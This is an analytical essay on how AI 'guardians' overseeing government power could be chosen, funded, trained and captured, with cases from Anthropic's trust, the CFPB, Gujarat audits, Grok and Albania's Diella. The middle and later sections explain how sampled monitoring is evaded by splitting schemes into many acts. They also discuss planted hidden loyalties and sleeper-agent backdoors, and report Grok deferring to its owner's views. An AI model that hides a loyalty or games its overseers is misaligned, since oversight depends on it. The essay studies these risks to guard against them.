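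Anthropic announced in 2023 that its board had chosen the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search, and that trustees would elect all later ones. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the rules, which they helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments but make the decision themselves. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them. They hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026.

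The short terms could let insiders capture the board faster. If trustees vote by simple majority, three who agree could decline to re-elect the other two and replace them within a year. Because trustees on a self-renewing board choose their own successors, outsiders can't easily correct this, or a slower drift in the kind of person the trustees favour.

Four people were serving as trustees in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was the only one left of the original five. The others were Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. According to the company's announcement of the move, he had been a trustee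 only since January.

Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. His move does show that a rule against owning shares does not cover another large financial interest, a possible future salary. A guardian's charter could close that gap by barring its governors from working for any company they had overseen until, say, five years after they step down, though this would put off some good candidates.

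The Trust's control of the board has been less steady than the rules imply. When the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic said that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority. By 7 October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive broke ties under the company's rules at the time. The Trust had therefore lost its working majority, at least temporarily, without any rule change. The Trust kept the right to elect four of the seven directors when the company's shares began trading in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has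 pared gains since* (2026).

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe that protects investors, and say that the required share rises over time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people the Trust is meant to check already hold most of the votes they would need to override it. Outsiders could not easily verify the exact mechanism in early October because the trust agreement was not public.

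Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, while the four serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. This change in backgrounds isn't evidence of capture, and a former central banker may know more than most engineers about resisting pressure. But the company chose the first trustees, who set the direction of a board that chooses its own new members.

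The company's officers also keep some influence over its directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee that handles nominations. The board will move to staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, which would slow any attempt to replace the directors.

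### Drawing lots

If the final choice is made by random draw, nobody can promise a candidate the job, and a company gains little from befriending one possible governor out of many. Many countries pick jurors by random draw, and Venice chose its doge for centuries through alternating rounds of lots and votes.

Even if guardians are drawn at random, someone has to decide who qualifies, so anyone trying to capture them would try to shape the pool. Suppose that twenty people qualify, eight of them lean towards the government, and five are drawn. The chance that a majority of the five lean towards the government is about 30%. If the government rewrites the qualifications so that twelve of the twenty lean its way, the chance rises to about 70%.

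It could also find fault with the procedure and insist on a second draw. With the original pool, a second draw raises the chance of at least one favourable panel from 30% to about 50%. The date, method and list of names would all have to be public before the draw.

### When the appointee is a model

Selecting an AI system is a kind of procurement, and the buyer can learn much more about a candidate than a president can about a judicial nominee. Nominees usually decline to say how they would rule on a particular case, and their past decisions are an imperfect guide. For example, George H. W. Bush appointed David Souter to the US Supreme Court in 1990, and Souter later voted mostly with the court's liberals.

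Before choosing an AI guardian, the selector can test an exact copy of each candidate on thousands of mock cases. If a minister hopes to dismiss the electoral commission, the ministry can put that case to every candidate in a hundred different wordings.

A constructed example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that candidates' leanings, from hostile to favourable towards the selector, follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Let r be the correlation between a candidate's record, or test results, and later conduct. A selector who picks the most favourable of n candidates can then expect an appointee who leans

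r × m(n)

standard deviations further towards the selector than the average candidate. Here m(n) is the average of the highest value among n random draws from the curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100.

The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 for people and 0.95 for models. The table gives the selector's expected gain in standard deviations.

| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
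|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 candidates | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Best of 100 candidates | 1.3 | 2.4 |

A president choosing among ten people gains about 0.8 standard deviations, which puts the typical appointee further towards the president than 78% of candidates. A ministry choosing among 100 models gains about 2.4, which puts the typical choice further towards the ministry than 99% of the models. Better prediction and a longer list both increase the gain, and their effects multiply.

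The selector also gets a more reliable appointee. Suppose an action is so dubious that only candidates whose support for the government is more than one standard deviation above average would approve it. A candidate picked at random would approve it 16% of the time, a hand-picked person about 40% of the time, and a hand-picked model more than 99% of the time.

No one has measured these correlations for guardians, and 0.95 may be too high. A real emergency could differ from every mock case, and a model may behave differently when a case looks like a test. The hundred candidates might also be slight variations on one base model. If their leanings varied only a third as much as those of unrelated models, the gain would shrink to about 0.8, the same as for the president. Still, a developer can produce variants cheaply by changing instructions or adding training, which makes long lists of candidates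 easy to come by. (How training forms a model's leanings is a matter for the guardian's operator.)

Testing also shows the ministry which descriptions of a dismissal each model approves and which it refuses. Selecting judges offers no close equivalent. Even if a neutral body then chose the guardian, the ministry would already know how to word its request.

### A buyer who is also the one to be checked

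Governments already buy a lot of general-purpose AI. The US government signed agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies that year. None of these systems is a guardian, but the same officials might well buy one in a similar way.

A US executive order already requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. President Trump issued it in July 2025 under the title "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought supports both requirements and would like Congress to refine them and put them into law.

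Forethought also considers current methods of measuring these qualities insufficient, which is a serious weakness in a rule for buying guardians. If nobody can measure neutrality well, the contracting agency has wide freedom to decide which models are neutral, and a supplier that wants the contract will try to guess what the agency will accept. The order's title suggests fairly strongly which bias worried the president. Any president can also revoke or rewrite an executive order without asking Congress.

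Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe the underlying conflict of interest in a 2026 essay. Executive agencies have good reasons to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for one that favours the executive. Yet according to the essay, every institution currently able to evaluate the most advanced models for government is inside the executive branch, and the results are classified.

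The executive can also press companies for a favourable model, because it awards the contracts, licenses exports of the chips that AI companies depend on, and can bring competition cases against them. A company might even supply a loyal model unprompted if it expects that model to win approval faster. As a precedent for pressure, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts. A federal appeals court found these efforts unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

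The claim that the executive has *no* incentive to look is slightly overstated, because a new administration would want to know whether its predecessor had left behind models loyal to the old president. But it might keep the finding secret and order a model loyal to itself, which it would have little interest in checking.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch, with legal authority to test the models that government uses. This would help most when the president's opponents control Congress. If the president's party controls it, the legislators who fund and supervise the team may have no more interest than the president in finding a bias that helps them both.

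The essay suggests that independent researchers audit the commercial versions of the same models until Congress acts. Such audits would be cheap, and a company that routinely allowed them would find it easier to refuse a request to give a model a hidden loyalty. However, the essay also describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only with access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A team that could only send the model questions failed, and most outside researchers have no more access than that to commercial models. The government may also use a version that the public never sees, with different instructions or extra training.

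### Making it harder to shop for a verdict

One possible remedy is for an examining body to write the mock cases, keep them secret, and give the selector only a competence score. The ministry then could not rank the candidates by how they handled the dismissal of an electoral commission.

Sealing the official tests doesn't stop the ministry from writing its own, however. If a candidate is on general sale, or closely resembles a model that is, anyone can test it privately. A purpose-built guardian could be kept from outsiders until the choice was made, but its developer would have tested it thoroughly and could pass on the results. The examiners would also gain much of the selector's power, since they would decide what counts as a competent answer. One examiner might consider a model that often halts government actions careful, while another might consider it useless.

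Another approach is to let the government's opponents run the same tests and strike out candidates, much as lawyers on both sides can remove some jurors in an American trial. If 101 models are ranked from least to most favourable to the government and the two sides take turns to strike one, the government removes the models most hostile to it and the opposition removes the most favourable. After fifty strikes each, only the middle model is left, and the selector's gain falls from 2.4 standard deviations to about zero.

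This depends on both sides having the same information. Testing thousands of cases on 101 models takes computing power and staff, which a small opposition party may not have. Even with equal access to question the models, neither side could detect a planted loyalty that way, though an official who had arranged one with the developer would already know about it. Opponents would need the weights and training data, which companies guard as trade secrets. The two sides might also, like the German parties, agree on something the public would dislike, such as a guardian that is lenient toward whichever government is in power, because each side expects to govern eventually.

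A random draw from a list of qualified models would stop the ministry from picking its favourite. But the qualifications matter even more than they do with people, because testing lets the ministry use them to shape the list precisely. Suppose the ministry finds a respectable-sounding technical standard that happens to exclude the less favourable half of the models. A fair draw from the remaining half would still give the ministry an expected gain of about 0.76 standard deviations, almost exactly what the president gained by hand-picking the best of ten people.

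A company could also skew the draw in its favor by entering a dozen versions of one model. Allowing each developer only one entry would prevent that, but the list might then contain only five or six names for five places, so the draw would exclude at most one of them.

Combining the remedies would address some of their weaknesses. Both sides could test the candidates with full access and strike the ones they distrust most, and a public draw could then choose among the rest. The ministry would find it harder to steer the result towards one model, and people with a reason to object would at least examine a rigged list before the draw. No government has tried this with AI systems, and it would still need several developers able to build a guardian and willing to hand over the weights.

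## Who would pay for each guardian?

A well-chosen guardian can still fail if it is underfunded. Courts spend most of their budgets on people, so a cut shows up as vacancies and a growing backlog. An AI guardian's main cost would be computing power, which its funder could reduce overnight without dismissing anyone. The guardian could then avoid a backlog by spending less effort on each case or examining fewer cases.

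### What a budget cut would do

The five guardians must approve any action that changes who holds public authority. A minister could prepare for such an action, or make it unnecessary, through smaller acts that need no approval, such as moving an election official's staff to another department or changing who receives certain reports. AI agents might carry out millions of these acts a year, so a guardian would probably review only a sample.

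If a guardian reviews a randomly chosen share p of the acts, a scheme that consists of n of them escapes review completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of acts reviewed | Chance that 10 linked acts all escape | Chance that 20 linked acts all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 60% |

Halving the budget of a guardian that reviews 10% of acts triples the chance that a 20-act scheme gets through, from 12% to 36%, even if the charter, governors and voting rule stay the same. The share of reviewed acts that the guardian objects to might barely change, so its published record would look normal. Keeping the budget flat while the number of acts doubles has the same effect without anyone voting for a cut.

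The formula assumes that one reviewed act is enough to expose the scheme, which is optimistic because most of the acts would look harmless individually. If the guardian recognises a suspicious act only half the time, reviewing 10% of acts works no better than reviewing 5% perfectly, so making every review shallower can weaken detection as much as halving the number of reviews. A guardian that concentrated on riskier acts would do better than one that sampled at random, at least until the schemers learned what it looked for.

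Tax collection offers a human precedent for how budget cuts can weaken enforcement even while the offence remains illegal. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020) that Congress had cut the tax agency's funding by 20% after inflation since 2010. By 2018 the share of individual tax returns it examined had fallen by 46%.

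A charter could make such a cut visible by requiring the operator to publish how many acts were eligible for review, how many the guardian reviewed, and how much computing power it used on each. It could also guarantee a level of protection instead of a sum of money. For example, to keep a 20-act scheme's chance of escape to 1%, the guardian would have to review about 21% of acts, whatever that cost.

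### Budgets within a government's reach

Many regulators depend on money that the legislature approves each year. This keeps them answerable to elected politicians, but it also lets those politicians punish them through the budget. A government with a legislative majority could respond to a guardian's refusal by cutting the guardian's computing budget the next year and calling the cut an efficiency saving.

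The Federal Reserve avoids this by funding itself, mainly with interest on the bonds it owns. It sends what is left after costs to the Treasury. It has survived prolonged losses without asking Congress for help, because it can create money to pay its bills and make up the losses from later profits. Politicians therefore have to put pressure on it in other ways, such as attacking how it spends its money. In 2025, while the president was demanding lower interest rates, the White House criticised the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over the cost of renovating its headquarters.

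A guardian could not create money, so to fund itself it would have to sell something, perhaps reviews for private companies. It would then have an incentive to please its customers.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried a third arrangement after the 2008 financial crisis, when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. The statute funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, up to a cap, and asks the Fed for that amount.

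At first the president could dismiss the director only for cause. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020 but upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, as The Washington Times (2025) recounted. Lenders had argued that the bureau's standing claim on public money violated the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. The court held, by seven votes to two, that a law naming the source and purpose of the money is an appropriation, even if Congress doesn't renew it each year.

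The funding looked secure for less than a year. In February 2025 Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, also became the bureau's acting director. He requested no money from the Fed for the next quarter, saying the bureau already had enough in reserve. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's annual requests from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which lowered it from about $820 million to about $450 million.

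In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "earnings" meant profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer. Vought told a federal court that requesting more money would be unlawful.

The case depended on whether "earnings" means what an organisation takes in or what it has left after expenses. Judge Amy Berman Jackson held on 30 December 2025 that it means revenue. *District Court Refuses To Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB* (Kaplinsky, 2026) lists some of the evidence she considered. Dictionaries supported her reading, the bureau had taken the same view in court as recently as 2024, and Powell had told Congress that the Fed had to pay even while it was making losses. She called the new reading, that earnings means profit, an "unsupported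 and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, according to Fortune (2025).

Alan Kaplinsky, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, argues in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) that her reading misapplies the accounting principles that govern the Fed, relies too much on past practice, and raises a constitutional problem of its own. People do use "earnings" to mean profits, but that reading is hard to square with the purpose of the arrangement. Kaplinsky's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision To The Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a second judge, Edward Davila, pointed out in March 2026 that it would expose the bureau to "intermittent defunding" whenever the Fed's balance sheet changed.

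Vought requested $145 million for the first quarter of 2026 soon after Jackson's ruling. Kaplinsky (2026), in *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed*, suggests that the Fed may have returned to profit by then, which would have made the profits reading irrelevant for the time being. Davila ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date, and the bureau appealed in May. In September a federal court in Oregon became the third to reject the profits reading. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes the Oregon ruling as the first in the dispute to rest partly on the Constitution, because the court held that refusing the money violated the separation of powers.

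So the bureau has kept its funding, under a lower cap, but has stopped doing much of its work. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one enforcement case since announcing its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Its staff had shrunk by almost 40% through retirements and voluntary departures, and a plan to cut 67% of the workforce was still in litigation. A future director may reverse these changes, which the bureau says reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority.

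All eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the CFPB's old funding and make it permanent, according to Berry (2026) in *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but the president can veto the bill.

The funding rule, meant to protect the bureau from Congress, did little to protect it from its own director. The director had to request the money, and after 2020 the president could fire the director at will. A guardian's charter could remove the need for a request by making payments automatic, and could tie the amount to a published figure that needs little interpretation, such as last year's total government spending. Neither change would have saved the bureau's examinations, because a director who doesn't want to examine anyone can leave the money unspent.

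### Letting the companies pay

If the companies under review fund a guardian, taxpayers don't have to, and the government has less control over the guardian. How much influence the companies gain depends on what the payment is for and who can withdraw it.

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and fees now provide nearly half of the agency's budget. A company owes the fee for an application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a rival regulator, so it has little chance to buy a particular decision. The companies have influence as a group, because the law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with them over what it will do with the money, including how fast it will review new drugs.

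Those deadlines may have made reviews less reliable. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. A guardian that charged a fee per case and promised an answer within a day could face the same pressure, and would have to rush if its computing power ran short. The charter would need to specify whether a case counts as approved or refused if the deadline passes without a decision, because a captor who could slow the guardian down would benefit from automatic approval.

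Credit-rating agencies and company auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, since the company they assess usually chooses them and can replace them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions in consulting fees from it, and failed to expose Enron's accounting fraud before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a body to oversee auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audit, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

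Scandals don't show how common the problem is, because nobody investigates the audits of companies that stay solvent as thoroughly. Measuring it requires independently checking a representative sample of audits, as a group of economists did in India.

### An experiment in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. The system had respectable formal safeguards: auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

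The economists took all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks
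- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, so the accuracy of readings could be checked in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
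| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit when engineers repeated them | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Some auditors had probably not taken the readings. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than a proper audit would have cost at most plants.

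Many audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest reports from a guardian would similarly accomplish little if nobody acted on them.

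The experiment doesn't show how much each of the four changes achieved, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more careful, but the economists did not randomise its timing. They argue that the other parts depend on one another. A fixed fee from a pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. Gujarat therefore doesn't prove that pooled payment alone keeps auditors honest. The economists also raised the pool's money themselves, so they didn't test whether an industry can pay for its own auditors through a levy without gaining influence over them.

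Gujarat's regulator later required random assignment and repeat checks for all such audits, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The experiment lasted only two years, and the economists warn that auditors and the people who check them might start to collude over a longer period.

For guardians, the repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but no instrument measures how much a dismissal weakens human control. Someone could cheaply rerun a sample of cases on a sealed copy of the guardian with full computing power. If the sealed copy reached different decisions, that would suggest the working version had too little computing power or that somebody had altered it. This check would miss a bias that was there from the start, because it would affect both copies equally.

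### A common fund for AI assessment

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would replace today's mixture of donations and direct payments from AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would move them to a different company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI companies founded, would bring the first contributors together and supply the initial money.

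The proposal covers assessments of AI models, but a similar fund could pay for guardians. Such a fund would remove the conflict of interest that ruined the audits in Gujarat, because no company could dismiss an assessor who reported something unwelcome. Contributions would also grow automatically as companies spent more on AI.

The companies would still have influence as a group. Although they compete for customers, they all benefit from lenient assessment, and they could all complain to the fund about the same strict assessor. If the fund were voluntary, they could also threaten to leave. If two of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose 40% of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The American body that oversees company auditors, for example, gets most of its income from a compulsory fee on listed companies. But a levy needs a law, and the government that collects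 it may then want a say in how the fund spends it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president nominates, has to approve the audit body's budget each year.

Capital spending is also a poor basis for the levy. Companies that rent most of their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, count much of that cost as an operating expense. The data centre's owner would owe the contribution instead, and might dispute how much of the building served general-purpose AI. The CFPB's experience with the word "earnings" suggests that someone would eventually fight over the definition. A levy on all spending on AI computing, whether the machines were owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

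The proposal also lacks two of the protections in the Gujarat package: random selection of assessors and unannounced repeat assessments. The fund's managers would choose the assessors, which makes the managers worth capturing. Koivula and Tlaie do want a protected channel for assessors to report interference. A government could add both missing protections fairly cheaply.

### Paying years in advance

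A legislature could instead approve a guardian's funding for five or ten years at a time. The guardian could then refuse a government request without risking next year's budget.

A promise of future money may be worth little, because a majority large enough to withhold money can usually also cancel money already approved. Since the 1970s, Congress had approved funding for American public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down.

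Paying the whole sum into a separate trust at the start would make the money much harder to take back, but it would also leave voters with less control. If the guardian proved incompetent or biased, its governors could go on spending for years after the public had lost confidence in them. The charter could let a court freeze the trust on narrow grounds, such as fraud, although that would give anyone trying to capture the guardian a reason to influence the court.

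Near the end of a funding period, a guardian's governors would have reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Ending the five guardians' funding periods in different years would limit the damage at any one time. But, as with the governors' terms, the periods would have to last twenty years to keep three of the five guardians out of reach of a leader who serves for eight, and nobody can predict a guardian's computing bill that far ahead.

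A large enough endowment would never need renewing, since the guardian could live on the investment returns. If its costs start at C a year and grow at a rate g, and the investments earn a higher rate r, the endowment must be at least

C / (r − g)

A guardian that costs $100 million a year would need an endowment of $2.5 billion to run indefinitely, assuming its costs don't grow and the endowment earns 4% a year after inflation. If costs grow as fast as the returns or faster, no endowment is large enough to fund it forever. At the same 4% return, $1 billion would last about thirteen years if spending stayed at $100 million, but less than six if spending rose by 30% a year. Computing power may get cheaper, but the number of AI agents to watch could grow faster than prices fall.

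The best-known endowed overseer in technology is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and expected the money to last about six years. Meta added $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back or reduce a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. The board has overturned Meta's decision in most of the cases it has decided.

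That record is mildly encouraging, but restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little. The board's broader policy recommendations, which could cost more, are not binding. Because the trust spends its capital and not just the returns, the board will eventually need more money from Meta. A founder would have a much stronger reason to stop funding a guardian that had the power to stop a profitable product.

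### When the supplier is under review

Even a guardian with a secure income could still depend on AI companies for computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power that a guardian could use. All three develop AI and own stakes in other developers (Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI). A guardian that reviewed AI agents from any of these companies might therefore be renting its machines from a company with an interest in the result.

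The supplier could raise prices at the end of a contract, or give other customers priority when machines were scarce. Either would lower the share of acts the guardian could review, and would be less obvious than cutting it off because the supplier could give ordinary commercial reasons. Free computing credits could be even more effective. A guardian that accepted them might expand its reviews, come to rely on the extra capacity, and then lose it after a decision the supplier disliked. A charter could ban such gifts, or at least exclude them when calculating whether the guardian has enough money.

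The guardian could pay several years in advance for a fixed amount of computing capacity. This would protect it against price rises and shortages, but it could get stuck with ageing hardware, because AI chips improve quickly. It could also split its work between two suppliers. To keep running if one failed, it would need enough capacity at each, which could nearly double the cost.

Publicly owned computers would free the guardian from the companies but return control of the machines to the government. If a ministry ran the data centre, a minister with no power over the guardian's budget might still schedule maintenance for the week of an election. The guardian's governors could own the machines themselves, which would probably be the safest choice for cases that need formal approval. Those cases are rare enough for a modest data centre to handle. The sampling of millions of smaller acts could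 run on rented machines, because a slowdown there would do less immediate harm.

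## Who would train and operate each guardian?

Whoever trains a guardian sets its tendencies to approve, refuse or ask for more information, and can change them after it is appointed. No government has that power over a judge or a central bank governor.

A guardian's operator could change it in an afternoon. Human overseers also change their minds, and regulators sometimes adopt the industry's view, but this usually takes years and happens in front of colleagues who can object.

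### From base model to update

A guardian's behaviour depends on several layers, and different people could control each of them.

| Layer | Who could hold it | Who would probably notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An AI company | Almost nobody outside the company |
| Further training | The same company or a contractor | Testers, if they ask the right questions |
| Written principles | The governors or the company | Any reader, if the text is public |
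| Standing instructions | The operator | Anyone allowed to see the current text |
| Data and tools | The operator and the agencies that keep the records | People who find mistakes in their own files |
| Hosting | A cloud company, a ministry or the governors | Engineers at the data centre |
| Updates | Whoever can install a new version | Anyone who runs old and new versions on the same cases |

The *base model* learns from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. Training a leading one costs so much that a guardian's developers would almost certainly get theirs from an AI company. Nobody can read a model's dispositions directly from its billions of weights, and later training doesn't reliably remove a problem. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a behaviour in models they called "sleeper agents", and standard safety training didn't remove it.

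*Further training* turns the base model into a guardian. Trainers show it examples of good decisions and reward the answers that their graders prefer. This costs far less than making the base model. A trainer could make a guardian lenient about emergency decrees by having the graders prefer lenient answers in those cases.

The effects can also spread further than the trainer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. A clumsy attempt to bias a guardian might therefore show up in unrelated cases, which would make it easier to catch.

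Written principles describe the behaviour the trainers want. Rewriting them doesn't change a guardian until someone trains it on the new text or adds the text to its instructions. The graders could also start applying the principles differently without any change to the wording, which is more worrying.

*Standing instructions*, often called a system prompt, are text that the operator places in front of every case. Editing them takes minutes, requires no training and affects the very next decision. An operator could add a sentence before the guardian considers the dismissal of the electoral commission, and delete it afterwards. If the sentence is there for two hours and inspectors look at one random moment each week, the chance that they see it at any point in the year is

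1 − (1 − 2/8,760)⁵² ≈ 1.2%

since a year has 8,760 hours. Inspectors would need a continuous record.

The guardian's *data and tools* determine what information it has about a case. If an official's file falsely records a fraud conviction, a guardian that works as intended may still approve her dismissal. Whoever controls *hosting* can copy the model and test cases on it in private, or replace it with another model. The host could also leave the model unchanged and change "refuse" to "approve" in its output.

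*Updates* can replace all the other layers at once. AI companies eventually stop supporting old models, so a guardian built on a commercial model would have to move to a newer one. Each move would give someone trying to capture the guardian another chance to alter it, with a legitimate-sounding reason for the change.

A minister trying to capture a guardian before a vote next week would target its instructions, because changes to them take effect immediately and leave nothing behind in the model. A company planning ten years ahead would do better to target the base model, where a bias is harder to find.

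### Grok's instructions

Grok shows how much standing instructions can change a chatbot's behavior. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and lets it reply to posts on X, the social network Musk also owns.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had added it without approval.

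On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that required it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company admitted that the person had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

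Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update to the code surrounding the model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to worry about offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI apologised and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

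That July, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that it was xAI's product, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions to discourage this. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok deferred to its owner without being told to. A guardian might similarly infer what its operator would like and defer to it, and an inspector would not discover this by reading its instructions.

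These accounts come from xAI, and outsiders couldn't check most of them. They still show that a small edit can change a widely used system within hours, and that a review rule offers little protection if an employee can bypass it. The public noticed quickly because Grok's replies were public and the edits made some of them obviously out of place. An edit that affected only one kind of dismissal, in a guardian whose reasoning was confidential, would be much harder to spot.

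### Diella

In Albania, a single state agency built and runs an AI system with a ministerial title. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, described Albania as the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all tenders in which the government hires private companies. Rama promised that these tenders would be completely free of corruption.

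Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, says that Diella got no ministry, staff or budget of its own as minister and that AKSHI continued to run it. Nicole Anliker noted in a Swiss newspaper that AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister. So Rama appointed Diella and also supervised the agency that could alter it.

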